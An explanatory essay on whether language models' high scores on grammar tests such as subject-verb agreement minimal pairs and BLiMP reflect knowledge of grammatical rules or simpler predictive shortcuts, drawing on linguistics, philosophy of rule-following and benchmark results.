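# Whether success on grammar tests shows that a language model knows a rule or only predicts likely text

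## Grammar rules, sentence probability and how models are tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every word that could come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write by using these probabilities to pick one word at a time. For about a decade, linguists and computer scientists have tested such models on grammar, most often by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an almost identical incorrect one. Large models now pass most of these tests, but researchers disagree about what a pass shows. The model may have learned something equivalent to a rule of grammar, or it may have picked up a simpler regularity in its training text that happens to give the same answer.

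Much of the work tests one rule of English, subject-verb agreement. In the present tense, the form of the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural: "the key is rusty", but "the keys are rusty". Other nouns can come between the subject's main noun and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". The verb is plural even though the noun beside it, "cabinet", is singular, because the subject is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", whose main noun (linguists call it the head) is "keys". Agreement is therefore a structural rule, which means it depends on phrases and their roles rather than on the order of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason for testing models on agreement, because a language model processes words in sequence without a built-in representation of phrases and would have to learn about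 them from text.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses sentences of this kind to study neural networks. An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet", that is not the subject and would give the verb the wrong form if the verb agreed with it. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. In one of the paper's examples, ten words come between "building" and "is".

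A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have identified the subject, or it may have learned that "keys" and "are" often appear in the same sentence. It may also be following a shortcut, a simpler pattern that gives the same answer as the rule on many sentences. Agreeing with the first noun would also produce "are", but it fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles". Another shortcut, agreeing with the most recent noun, would give the wrong verb after "cabinet" but works whenever the subject is right next to the verb, as it usually is in ordinary prose. To test how well a model can do with such crude information, Linzen and colleagues trained a small network on Wikipedia sentences stripped of everything except the common nouns. It wrongly predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural only 4.2% of the time. A model tested on ordinary sentences could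 therefore score about 95% on agreement without any of the words that show how the sentence is put together.

### Predicting the next token

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, where a token is typically a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each position in a very large body of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) illustrates the output with the opening "Colorless green thoughts", after which the model might give "sleep" a probability of 0.3, "are" 0.2, "live" 0.1, and so on through its vocabulary.

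Nothing in this procedure mentions grammar. The simplest kind of language model, the n-gram model, makes it easy to see what goes into the numbers instead. An n-gram model predicts each word only from the few words before it, using counts; a bigram model looks at one preceding word, a trigram model at two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, work through an example from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in that collection and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. To get the probability of the sentence "I want english food", one multiplies the probability that a sentence starts with "i" by the probability of each later word given the one before it, and then by the probability that the sentence stops after "food":

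0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031

Jurafsky and Martin observe that some of these figures reflect syntax, since what follows "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective. Others reflect the situation, such as people starting with "I" when they talk to an assistant, or the culture, since callers in Berkeley wanted Chinese food far more often than English food. The model stores all of this in the same form, so a probability doesn't show which part of it comes from grammar.

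An n-gram model is also a useful baseline because we know exactly what it cannot do. When predicting the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a bigram model uses only the word "cabinet" and will normally favour "is". A five-gram model uses "keys to the cabinet", which includes the right noun, but the full context helps only if that exact sequence occurred in the training text with a verb after it. If the phrase is "the old cabinet" instead, "keys" is too far back for the model to use. The neural networks behind all current large models can use far longer stretches of preceding text, and they generalise to word combinations that did not occur in their training text.

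Developers train a base model only to predict text. They train a post-trained model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and all commercial chatbots are of this type. Futrell restricts himself to base models, most of them small enough to run on a laptop, as does much of the research. A base model's probabilities are estimates of what text is like. A post-trained model's answer to a question about grammar also depends on what its developers taught it about answering questions.

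### Scoring a pair of sentences

To compare two sentences, researchers need a probability for each sentence as a whole. This is the string probability, the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, each one given everything before it. Multiplying many small numbers soon produces a result too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice programs add logarithms:

log P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

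Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens and the upright bar means "given". Many papers instead use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. A token to which the model gives probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

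The standard test uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is grammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "*The keys to the cabinet is rusty", where the asterisk conventionally marks the ungrammatical sentence. The probabilities in the table are invented and chosen to give whole numbers of bits.

| Token | Invented probability in the "are" sentence | Surprisal (bits) | Invented probability in the "is" sentence | Surprisal (bits) |
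|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| keys | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| to | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| cabinet | 1/128 | 7 | 1/128 | 7 |
| are / is | 1/8 | 3 | 1/32 | 5 |
| rusty | 1/512 | 9 | 1/256 | 8 |
| Whole sentence | | 36 | | 37 |

The grammatical sentence has a surprisal of 36 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 in a hundred billion. The other sentence is half as probable, so the model gets this pair right. The score depends only on which sentence is more probable, not on how probable either one is or how large the gap is. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing at random would give 50%. In a real case, Futrell reports that GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "*The key to the cabinets are rusty". Hao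 makes the related point that a model can rank a pair correctly by treating the bad sentence as less likely, without treating it as wrong.

The table also shows that later words can offset a model's preference for the right verb. At the verb itself, the invented model favours "are" by four to one, but "rusty" is a little more probable after "is", which halves the advantage. If "rusty" had been more probable still in the "is" sentence, at 1/64, that sentence would have totalled 35 bits and the model would have failed the pair despite preferring the right verb. Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the critical word. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, explain why that is not always possible. "No students have ever lived here" and "*Most students have ever lived here" differ at the first word, but the error appears at "ever",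 so there is no single position at which to compare two candidates. They scored whole sentences and met the problem shown in the table. On sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", whole-sentence scoring put their network little above chance on main-verb agreement, although the network typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates and used them to test a five-gram model, a recurrent neural network (an older design than the ones in today's large models) and people recruited online. On the simplest pairs, such as "The author laughs" and "*The author laugh", the five-gram model scored 79%, the network 94% and the people 96%. The five-gram model relied only on counts. If it had seen the noun and verb together, it used that count, and otherwise it chose the more frequent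 form of the verb. When a prepositional phrase separated the noun and verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles", accuracy fell to 50% for the five-gram model, 57% for the network and 85% for the people. These pairs covered every combination of singular and plural nouns, so a model that always followed the nearest noun, or always chose the singular, would get exactly half of them right. The spread of scores on the harder sentences is therefore far more informative than the high scores on the easy ones. Later benchmarks such as BLiMP apply the same method to many more constructions.

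### Grammatical, acceptable and probable

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, whether or not it is likely or sensible. It is acceptable if speakers judge it natural, which depends on grammar but also on length, plausibility and ease of processing. It is probable, as the term is used here, if a model gives it a high string probability. Acceptability and probability can be measured directly, but linguists have to infer what is grammatical, largely from what speakers accept.

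The inference usually works, but it has well-known exceptions. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) lists several. One is a sentence whose subject contains a clause within a clause. "The key the guard the thief fooled dropped was rusty" breaks no rule of English, but hardly anyone can read it. Conversely, people often accept ungrammatical sentences like "*The key to the cabinets are rusty", and sometimes say them, because of the plural noun next to the verb.

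Chomsky (1957) made the most famous attempt to separate grammar from probability. In *Syntactic Structures*, he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, so meaning cannot distinguish them. Neither had ever occurred in English, and Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of either had. He argued that any statistical model would therefore have to rule out both as "equally 'remote'" from English. Yet an English speaker reads the original with the intonation of a normal sentence and the reversal as a list of unrelated words, and remembers the original much more easily. Similarly, "whale" and "of" may both have a frequency of zero after "I saw a fragile" in a speaker's past experience, but the speaker still knows at once which word fits. Chomsky concluded that grammar is independent of meaning and that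 probabilistic models offer no particular insight into the basic problems of syntax.

Chomsky was wrong about the two sentences. His claim that they are equally remote holds only for a model that gives zero probability to anything it has not seen, and Hao notes that working language models have never done this. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, trained a very simple model on newspaper text. The model learns sixteen hidden word classes from the text and predicts each word from the classes of the previous word. It made the original sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Sprouse and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Chomsky's wider argument, concede the point with their own trigram calculation, although their ratio is only about 38. Every language model has some way to generalize from sentences it has seen to ones it has not, and in Hao's reading,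 the claim that a learner needs this is the part of Chomsky's argument that survives.

Pereira's result also shows that a correct ranking is not by itself evidence of a structural rule. His model predicts each word from only the word before it. It has no representation of phrases or subjects, and in the sentence about the keys it would predict the verb from "cabinet" alone. Yet it ranks Chomsky's grammatical sentence above its reversal.

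Sprouse and colleagues took all 120 possible orders of Chomsky's five words, had people choose the more acceptable order in every possible pair, and turned the choices into acceptability ratings with the rating system used in chess. Very few orders did well, but three rated higher than Chomsky's own, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The ratings fell gradually, with no visible break between good and bad orders, whereas the traditional notion of grammaticality has only two values.

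Modern language models can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. Futrell reports that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "*Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because rare words lower the probability more than the error does. Minimal pairs are meant to remove such differences by keeping the length and nearly all of the words the same. But even a small change can affect probability for reasons other than grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of when comparing the probabilities in a minimal pair is sound. It also reports that GPT-2 rates "*The moon emerge" as more probable than "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon much more often than about several.

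### From a score to a rule

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began to test for things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. For agreement, the phenomenon is knowledge that a verb agrees with its subject, the task is a set of minimal pairs, the metric is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the claim is that the model knows the rule. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks covering many different abilities and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

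*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two traditional checks as the core of the original concept of construct validity. Tests of the same ability should give scores that rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A model with a general rule of agreement ought to apply it to both rare and common verbs, since the rule does not depend on frequency. But on the simplest agreement pairs, Marvin and Linzen's recurrent network was right every time with "is" and "are" and only 60% of the time with "swims". Its overall accuracy of 94% did not reveal this difference, and Marvin and Linzen remark that one would not expect such variation from fully abstract representations of syntax.

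Errors do not necessarily show that a model lacks a grammar rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule, because they have trouble with agreement in complex sentences. But people also find these sentences difficult, and few linguists would conclude from a person's slips that the person does not know how English verbs agree.

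A high score on sentences that test agreement shows that a model knows verbs agree with their subjects only if nothing simpler would have produced the same score on the same sentences. Whether something simpler would have done so depends on the test sentences and the training text at least as much as on the model. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) varies both. Each test sentence puts three nouns before the verb, along the lines of "Near the lake the dog by the tree barks", and the subject is the second noun. The sentences differ in whether the other two nouns match the subject in number, and in whether the subject appeared with that verb in the training text. When all three nouns are singular, a model could choose "barks" by matching the verb to the wrong noun, or because "dog" and "barks" often appeared together in training. Neither would explain a model choosing "barks" in "Near the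 lakes the dog by the trees barks" if "dog" and "barks" never appeared together in training.

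## What it would mean for a model to know a rule

Suppose a model chooses the correct verb form in thousands of sentences where neither the nearest noun nor a familiar pairing of words would help. Whether it knows that verbs agree with their subjects depends partly on what knowing a rule means. It could mean behaving as the rule prescribes, having some internal mechanism that implements the rule, or being able to state it. Philosophers distinguish these possibilities because each requires different evidence.

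### Conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge

A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever goes on inside it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog, but it may conform just as well to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils mean a dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule its behaviour matches. New test sentences can distinguish between grammar rules in the same way. The evidence for conformity is correct answers, especially on sentences unlike those in the training text. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, point out that a single sentence pair is weak evidence, because a model can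 get it right without having learned the generalisation. They use suites of typically 20 to 40 items that share a structure and differ in their words. Even a perfect score on such a suite would not show what causes the model's behaviour.

To say that a speaker has tacit knowledge of a rule is to make a claim about what causes the speaker's behavior. The philosopher Gareth Evans explained the idea in the early 1980s with a language of ten names and ten predicates, which yields a hundred sentences. One could describe a speaker's understanding of it with a hundred statements, one for each sentence, or with twenty statements about the words and one about how to combine them. Both descriptions fit everything the speaker does. Evans proposed looking at how the speaker learns and loses language to find out which is true. If someone learns a new name from one sentence and at once understands it with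 all ten predicates, or if a brain injury makes someone lose exactly the ten sentences that contain one name, then those ten sentences depend on one thing in the speaker's head. Martin Davies developed this into a general criterion, which Budding applies to language models. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the cases that the rule covers have what Davies calls a "causal common factor", a single internal state or mechanism that produces the right output in all of them.

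A model might handle agreement through an internal state that registers a plural subject and favours "are", "swim" and "know". Another model might have a separate link for each familiar pair, such as one from "keys" to "are" and one from "authors" to "laugh". The two could give identical answers on a given set of test sentences. Budding would tell them apart by intervening. Altering the shared state should change every verb that depends on it, while altering one stored link should disturb only one pair. Evans had to wait for an injury to see this in a person, but researchers can make the change themselves in a neural network. Futrell cites an experiment of this kind on a "plural" feature.

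Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. A network's pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close to each other, as they are in current models. She cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower, and its answers to differently worded questions changed too. The experiment concerns facts rather than grammar, so it supports the possibility of tacit grammatical knowledge but does not show that any model has it.

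Explicit knowledge of a rule means being able to state it and apply it deliberately. One can test for it by asking people what the rule is, but most would fail this test for most of the grammar of their own language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that speakers who supposedly know the rules can rarely say what they know. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes a similar point about children, who use language in sophisticated ways before they can judge sentences explicitly. People can also state a rule without reliably following it, as when a student of English recites the agreement rule but still says "the keys is".

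It would therefore be odd to require a model to have explicit knowledge of the rules before crediting it with grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object on these grounds to an experiment by Murphy and colleagues, who asked chatbots whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can refer to a group of aliens or to the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. They add that a model might use different machinery to answer questions about language than it uses to produce ordinary text. If so, its answer about a rule, right or wrong, would be poor evidence of what governs the verbs it produces.

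### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that behaviour can't settle which rule someone follows. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a strange function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If the person now answers 125 to 68 + 57, a sceptic can say the answer should have been 5, because the person meant quus all along. More sums can't rule this out, because the sceptic can always redefine quus with a higher threshold.

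It is easy to construct a quus-like rule for subject-verb agreement: the verb agrees with its subject unless more than thirty words come between them, in which case it is singular. A test can't distinguish this from the ordinary rule unless it includes gaps that long, and even then it can't rule out an exception at forty words.

This argument applies equally to English speakers, who have also produced only finitely many verbs. If it showed that language models don't know the agreement rule, it would show that English speakers don't know it either. The philosopher W. V. Quine made much the same complaint against Chomsky in 1970, but about human speakers. So the argument gives no reason to treat a model's correct answers with more suspicion than a person's.

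A test excludes only the rival explanations its sentences were built to exclude, and some rivals deserve more attention than others. Making the verb agree with the nearest noun is a simple shortcut that usually works, so a learner could easily end up with it. Nothing in the training text would lead a learner to the thirty-word exception. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, illustrate the general problem with a set of points on a graph. A straight line and a wiggly one can both pass through every point, and which one a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, the preferences it brings to the data. Children and neural networks must both have such a bias. Researchers can test by experiment whether a network's bias favours agreement with the subject over agreement with the nearest noun.

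Kripke also argued that looking inside a machine would not end the dispute. Any real calculating machine has a largest number it can handle, and its parts wear out. Whether a wrong answer is a malfunction or a correct value of some odd function depends on what the machine was supposed to compute, and its wiring alone doesn't settle that. This seems right, but internal evidence can still rule out some explanations. If one state drives the choice of verb in thousands of sentences, the model isn't relying on thousands of stored pairs, even if people can still disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes.

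### The lookup table

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that gives all the right answers without thinking. In Block's example, programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When a tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. A similar machine for grammar would use a table of all English sentences up to some length, each marked correct or incorrect. It would get full marks on any agreement test that used sentences within that length, but it would have no tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because each entry works independently of the others.

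We don't worry that other people are lookup tables, although we rarely see inside their heads. One good reason is that the table wouldn't fit in a brain. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a twenty-word sentence, there would be 10²⁰ possible sentences. Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, says that large models have billions to trillions of parameters. A model with a trillion would have one parameter for every hundred million of these sentences, so it couldn't store the table either. Piantadosi also asked ChatGPT for a story about how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and a web search for the story's opening words found no match. Block knew that his lookup-table machine was physically impossible, but it only had to be conceivable to show that intelligence can't simply consist in producing the right behaviour.

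Smaller tables are possible, however. Ten thousand nouns and five thousand verbs make 50 million pairs, which is not many for a model with a trillion parameters. Marvin and Linzen's five-gram model was essentially such a table, and it got most of their simplest sentence pairs right. Block's argument is therefore weak against a model's command of English as a whole, but much stronger against a test made of short sentences and common words. A model may also combine methods, storing pairs for frequent verbs and using something more general for the rest.

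### What "only predicts" leaves open

Language models are trained to predict the next word, but they could do so using a table, a set of shortcuts or a grammatical rule. A model could therefore understand grammar and still be predicting the next word, though people often treat these as alternatives.

A program can have a grammar rule written into it even if its only output is probabilities. For example, a programmer could write a small program that generates sentences with a singular subject and verb 60 per cent of the time, and a plural subject and verb the rest of the time. The program sometimes adds a phrase such as "to the cabinet" to the subject, with a noun that can be singular or plural. If it is used to predict the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", and that word is a verb, it gives all the probability to plural verbs because the programmer wrote the agreement rule into it.

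Linguists call a system of this type a probabilistic grammar. Futrell and Mahowald appeal to such grammars in their reply to critics, whose argument they call the "String Statistics Strawman". According to this argument, Chomsky proved that statistics over strings of words can't capture grammar, and language models learn from strings of words, so the models can't have learned grammar. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to concluding that people can represent only sounds because they learned their language from sounds. They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but that doesn't show that models have learned grammar.

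Piantadosi argues that language models do learn grammatical structure, because a model that infers the hidden structure of sentences will predict words better than one that doesn't. For example, knowing that the subject is "keys" helps a model predict "are". Training therefore favors something like a rule, but the pressure may be weak. The nouns-only network of Linzen and colleagues could already use shortcuts to get all but about one verb in 24 right, so a full agreement rule could improve on it only for those remaining verbs.

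Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, states this worry in more general terms. In his account, a scientist who chooses between hypotheses tries to minimise the sum of two lengths:

|H| + |D : H|

Here |H| is the length of the hypothesis, and |D : H| is the length of the data once the hypothesis has been used to compress it. A long list of special cases may fit the data perfectly, but its |H| is large. A short rule that covers the same cases keeps both lengths small. Katzir illustrates this with strings such as "abbcdd" and "aaaabccccd", which have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. Stating that pattern takes one line, however many strings there are. Language models are trained to minimise only |D : H|, which amounts to the total surprisal of the training text, so the objective does not penalise a long list of special cases that predicts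 well. Katzir cites ChatGPT's failure on this puzzle as a symptom of this. He documented that failure in 2023, so his case now depends mainly on the argument about training.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that large networks favour simple solutions even though nothing in the training objective requires simplicity. Networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their training data often generalise better than smaller ones. This undercuts the claim that a network would have no tendency to find a compact rule. But "agree with the nearest noun" is also compact, so a general preference for simplicity needn't favour a rule about phrases. Sceptics therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a rule just because it was trained to predict text, but they can still fairly ask for evidence of the mechanism behind each grammatical rule.

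### Whether models separate what is likely from what is correct

Katzir also argues that the output of a language model is the wrong kind of thing to express knowledge of grammar. He sorts sentences in two ways. The table shows his scheme, with his own example of a correct but improbable sentence and new examples of the other three kinds:

| | Probable | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The dog barked | The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded |
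| Incorrect | The label on the bottles are torn | Dog the a barked |

English speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical as well as whether it is likely. Katzir argues that language models output only probabilities and so can distinguish only likely sentences from unlikely ones. Danny Fox and Katzir made the same objection in a 2024 article, which Müller quotes in *Large Language Models* (2025). In 2023 Katzir gave ChatGPT the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical there.

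Futrell and Mahowald agree that probability is not grammaticality, but reply that grammar is one of several influences on a sentence's probability, along with word frequency, length and plausibility. They add that the same influences affect reading times and even the judgements on which linguists base their theories. Minimal pairs are meant to filter out the influences other than grammar, for both speakers and models. This is a good reply to the claim that probabilities contain no information about grammar, but it doesn't fully answer Katzir's point that speakers can themselves tell improbable sentences from ungrammatical ones. A person can say that the sentence about the cabbage is bizarre but correct, while a base model has no separate output for grammaticality.

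How much this matters depends on the sense of "know". Tacit knowledge requires grammar to make its own contribution inside the system, but the system doesn't have to report the distinction. If the small program described earlier slipped on 3% of its verbs, as people sometimes do, it would give singular verbs a probability of 3% after "The keys to the cabinet". An observer would see only probabilities that combine the rule and the slips, although the program keeps the two separate.

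Katzir's other main objection uses Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker does with it under limits of memory and attention. People have trouble understanding "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but with more time they often work it out. They also correct many of their own agreement errors when they reread a sentence. This suggests that they already had the knowledge and that something else caused the errors. In Katzir's view, nothing comes between a model's knowledge and its output, so all its errors are errors of competence. A model that makes the same agreement mistakes as people would then resemble them only on the surface.

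Recovery with more time is a sensible criterion, and we can apply it to models. In 2023, Katzir asked ChatGPT to think longer about a sentence of this kind, and its answer did not improve. Since then, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so extra time can now change the result. Even a base model is limited to a fixed amount of computation per token. It therefore seems too strong to say that models can't make performance errors. But the explanation is worth little if it can excuse any failure. For people, psychologists have independent evidence that memory limits cause the errors. Anyone who attributes a model's mistakes to performance needs similar evidence, for instance that the errors increase as sentences become more demanding and disappear when the model can do more computation.

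### Whether tests made for people carry over to models

Part of this dispute is about a separate question, whether language models are good theories of human language. Piantadosi thinks they are. He compares training to a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist writes one formula that combines both possibilities and uses the data to set the weight of each. On this view, adjusting a network's parameters is a search through a huge space of theories of language, even if identifying the theory it finds takes further work.

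Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict, and that we learn as much about human language from a model as we learn about how birds fly from an airplane. They also point out that a child hears at most about ten million tokens a year, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from 300 billion, or 30,000 years' worth at that rate. These are serious objections to treating a model as a theory of how children learn, but they have little bearing on whether the model knows the agreement rule, since one can know a rule after an enormous amount of practice. Another of their objections does bear on that question, which is that sets of test sentences often contain unintended cues. Neural networks are known to be good at exploiting such cues, so a high score may not reflect the principle that the test is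 named after.

Futrell and Mahowald agree with Kodner and colleagues that models don't replace linguistic theory, and with Piantadosi that models have learned real grammatical structure. Despite his objections, Katzir also does research with models. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), he explores with Ziv, Lan and colleagues how models could stand in for theories that assume little built-in knowledge of language. His experiments with Lan and Chemla test that kind of theory.

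Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, apply the comparison with birds and airplanes to the tests themselves. Linguists designed these tests to reveal human competence. Models don't learn language by the same mechanisms as people and have no competence in the human sense, so in their view the tests can measure how a model performs but can't support conclusions about what it knows. The argument has some merit, because a linguist who asks a person about a sentence can assume that the person hasn't memorised 50 million pairs of nouns and verbs, while an experimenter testing a model has to rule that out.

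A difference in mechanism shows that a model doesn't know grammar in the way people do, but it could still know grammar in some other way, just as airplanes fly differently from birds. If a single internal state makes verbs agree with their subjects across thousands of cases, the model meets Davies's criterion however it came to have that state. Futrell and Mahowald go further and expect some convergence between models and brains, because they think a hard problem has few solutions. They cite the history of vision research, where networks built to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. This is a reason to look for similarities in grammar, but that research still has to be done.

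All of these positions assume that there is a rule to know. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, dispute this even for people. They argue that speakers produce new sentences by combining flexible constructions that depend on frequency, context and function. If they are right, a model that handles "is" better than "swims" may be doing something that speakers also do to some degree. The model should then be compared with people tested on the same sentences, and neither should be judged against a perfectly uniform rule.

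## Benchmark scores and the simple patterns that can match them

A grammar benchmark is a fixed set of test sentences that researchers can run on any model, so different models' scores can be compared. The best known for English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote 67 templates, and a program filled each one with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 to make 1,000 minimal pairs, or 67,000 in all. The templates cover twelve areas of grammar. Six templates test subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "*These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Others test which noun a pronoun can refer to ("Carlos said that Lori helped him", but not "*Carlos said that Lori helped himself"), or which parts of a sentence a question word can leave behind ("Which bikes is John fixing?", but not "*Which is John fixing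 bikes?").

BLiMP has two human scores, which differ by eight points. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge each of five sentence pairs from every template. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgements matched it only 88.6% of the time. A model that scores 90% therefore does better than the typical rater but worse than the majority vote. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, suggest that 96.4% may be the more accurate baseline, partly because each rater saw only 335 pairs and a model has to rank all 67,000. Another reason to prefer it is that a majority vote cancels out most lapses of attention, so it comes closer to what speakers know, whereas 88.6% reflects how one person performs when paid by the item.

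The table gives some of the original results as percentages of pairs ranked correctly. The "islands" column covers the limits on question words, and the "polarity" column covers the word "ever", which is grammatical only in some contexts.

| | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Polarity | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-gram model | 61.2 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| Recurrent network | 69.8 | 80.1 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
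| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| Individual people | 88.6 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

The five-gram model learned its counts from 3.1 billion words of news text and still did poorly, so Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word combinations alone are unlikely to be enough to solve BLiMP. That seems right, but other shortcuts, such as making the verb agree with the first noun, can work across any number of words.

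Warstadt and colleagues also warn against treating a high score in one area as proof of humanlike knowledge. For example, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical and "*Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "find" needs an object and only "what" can supply it. With an object added, "Brett knew that many waiters find jobs" is grammatical and "*Brett knew what many waiters find jobs" is not. BLiMP has templates for both cases. All the models did more or less well when the object was present and failed when it was missing. A model that simply gave "that" a higher probability than "what" would produce the same results.

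### Other languages and newer models

BLiMP's templates sometimes produce strange sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". For *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) instead took real sentences from collections that linguists had annotated, and a program swapped the verb for a form that doesn't agree with the subject. The program first had to check that the swap would create an error. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so a model that preferred the singular there would be right. The dataset has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement.

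The two best of the 42 models tested, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged 90.2% across the languages. On English, the largest models from each family scored between 96% and 99.5%. Some of the errors had little to do with grammar. A model was more likely to fail if its vocabulary split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one, because each extra piece multiplies the string's probability by another number below one.

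*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark for words like "ever" and "anymore", which linguists call negative polarity items because they mostly need a negative context. "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "*She drinks milk anymore" is not. The benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0%, against 63.2% for five-gram models, and all twelve scored above 98% on the English pairs. GPT-2's 78.9% on BLiMP's polarity pairs is therefore a very outdated guide to what models can do.

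Automatically constructed pairs can also lack the contrast they are meant to test. Before the final clean-up, Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to check samples of the pairs, and the speakers rejected 9.6% of them overall and 30% of the English ones for this reason. The samples deliberately included pairs that models got badly wrong, so the share of faulty pairs in the full set was probably lower.

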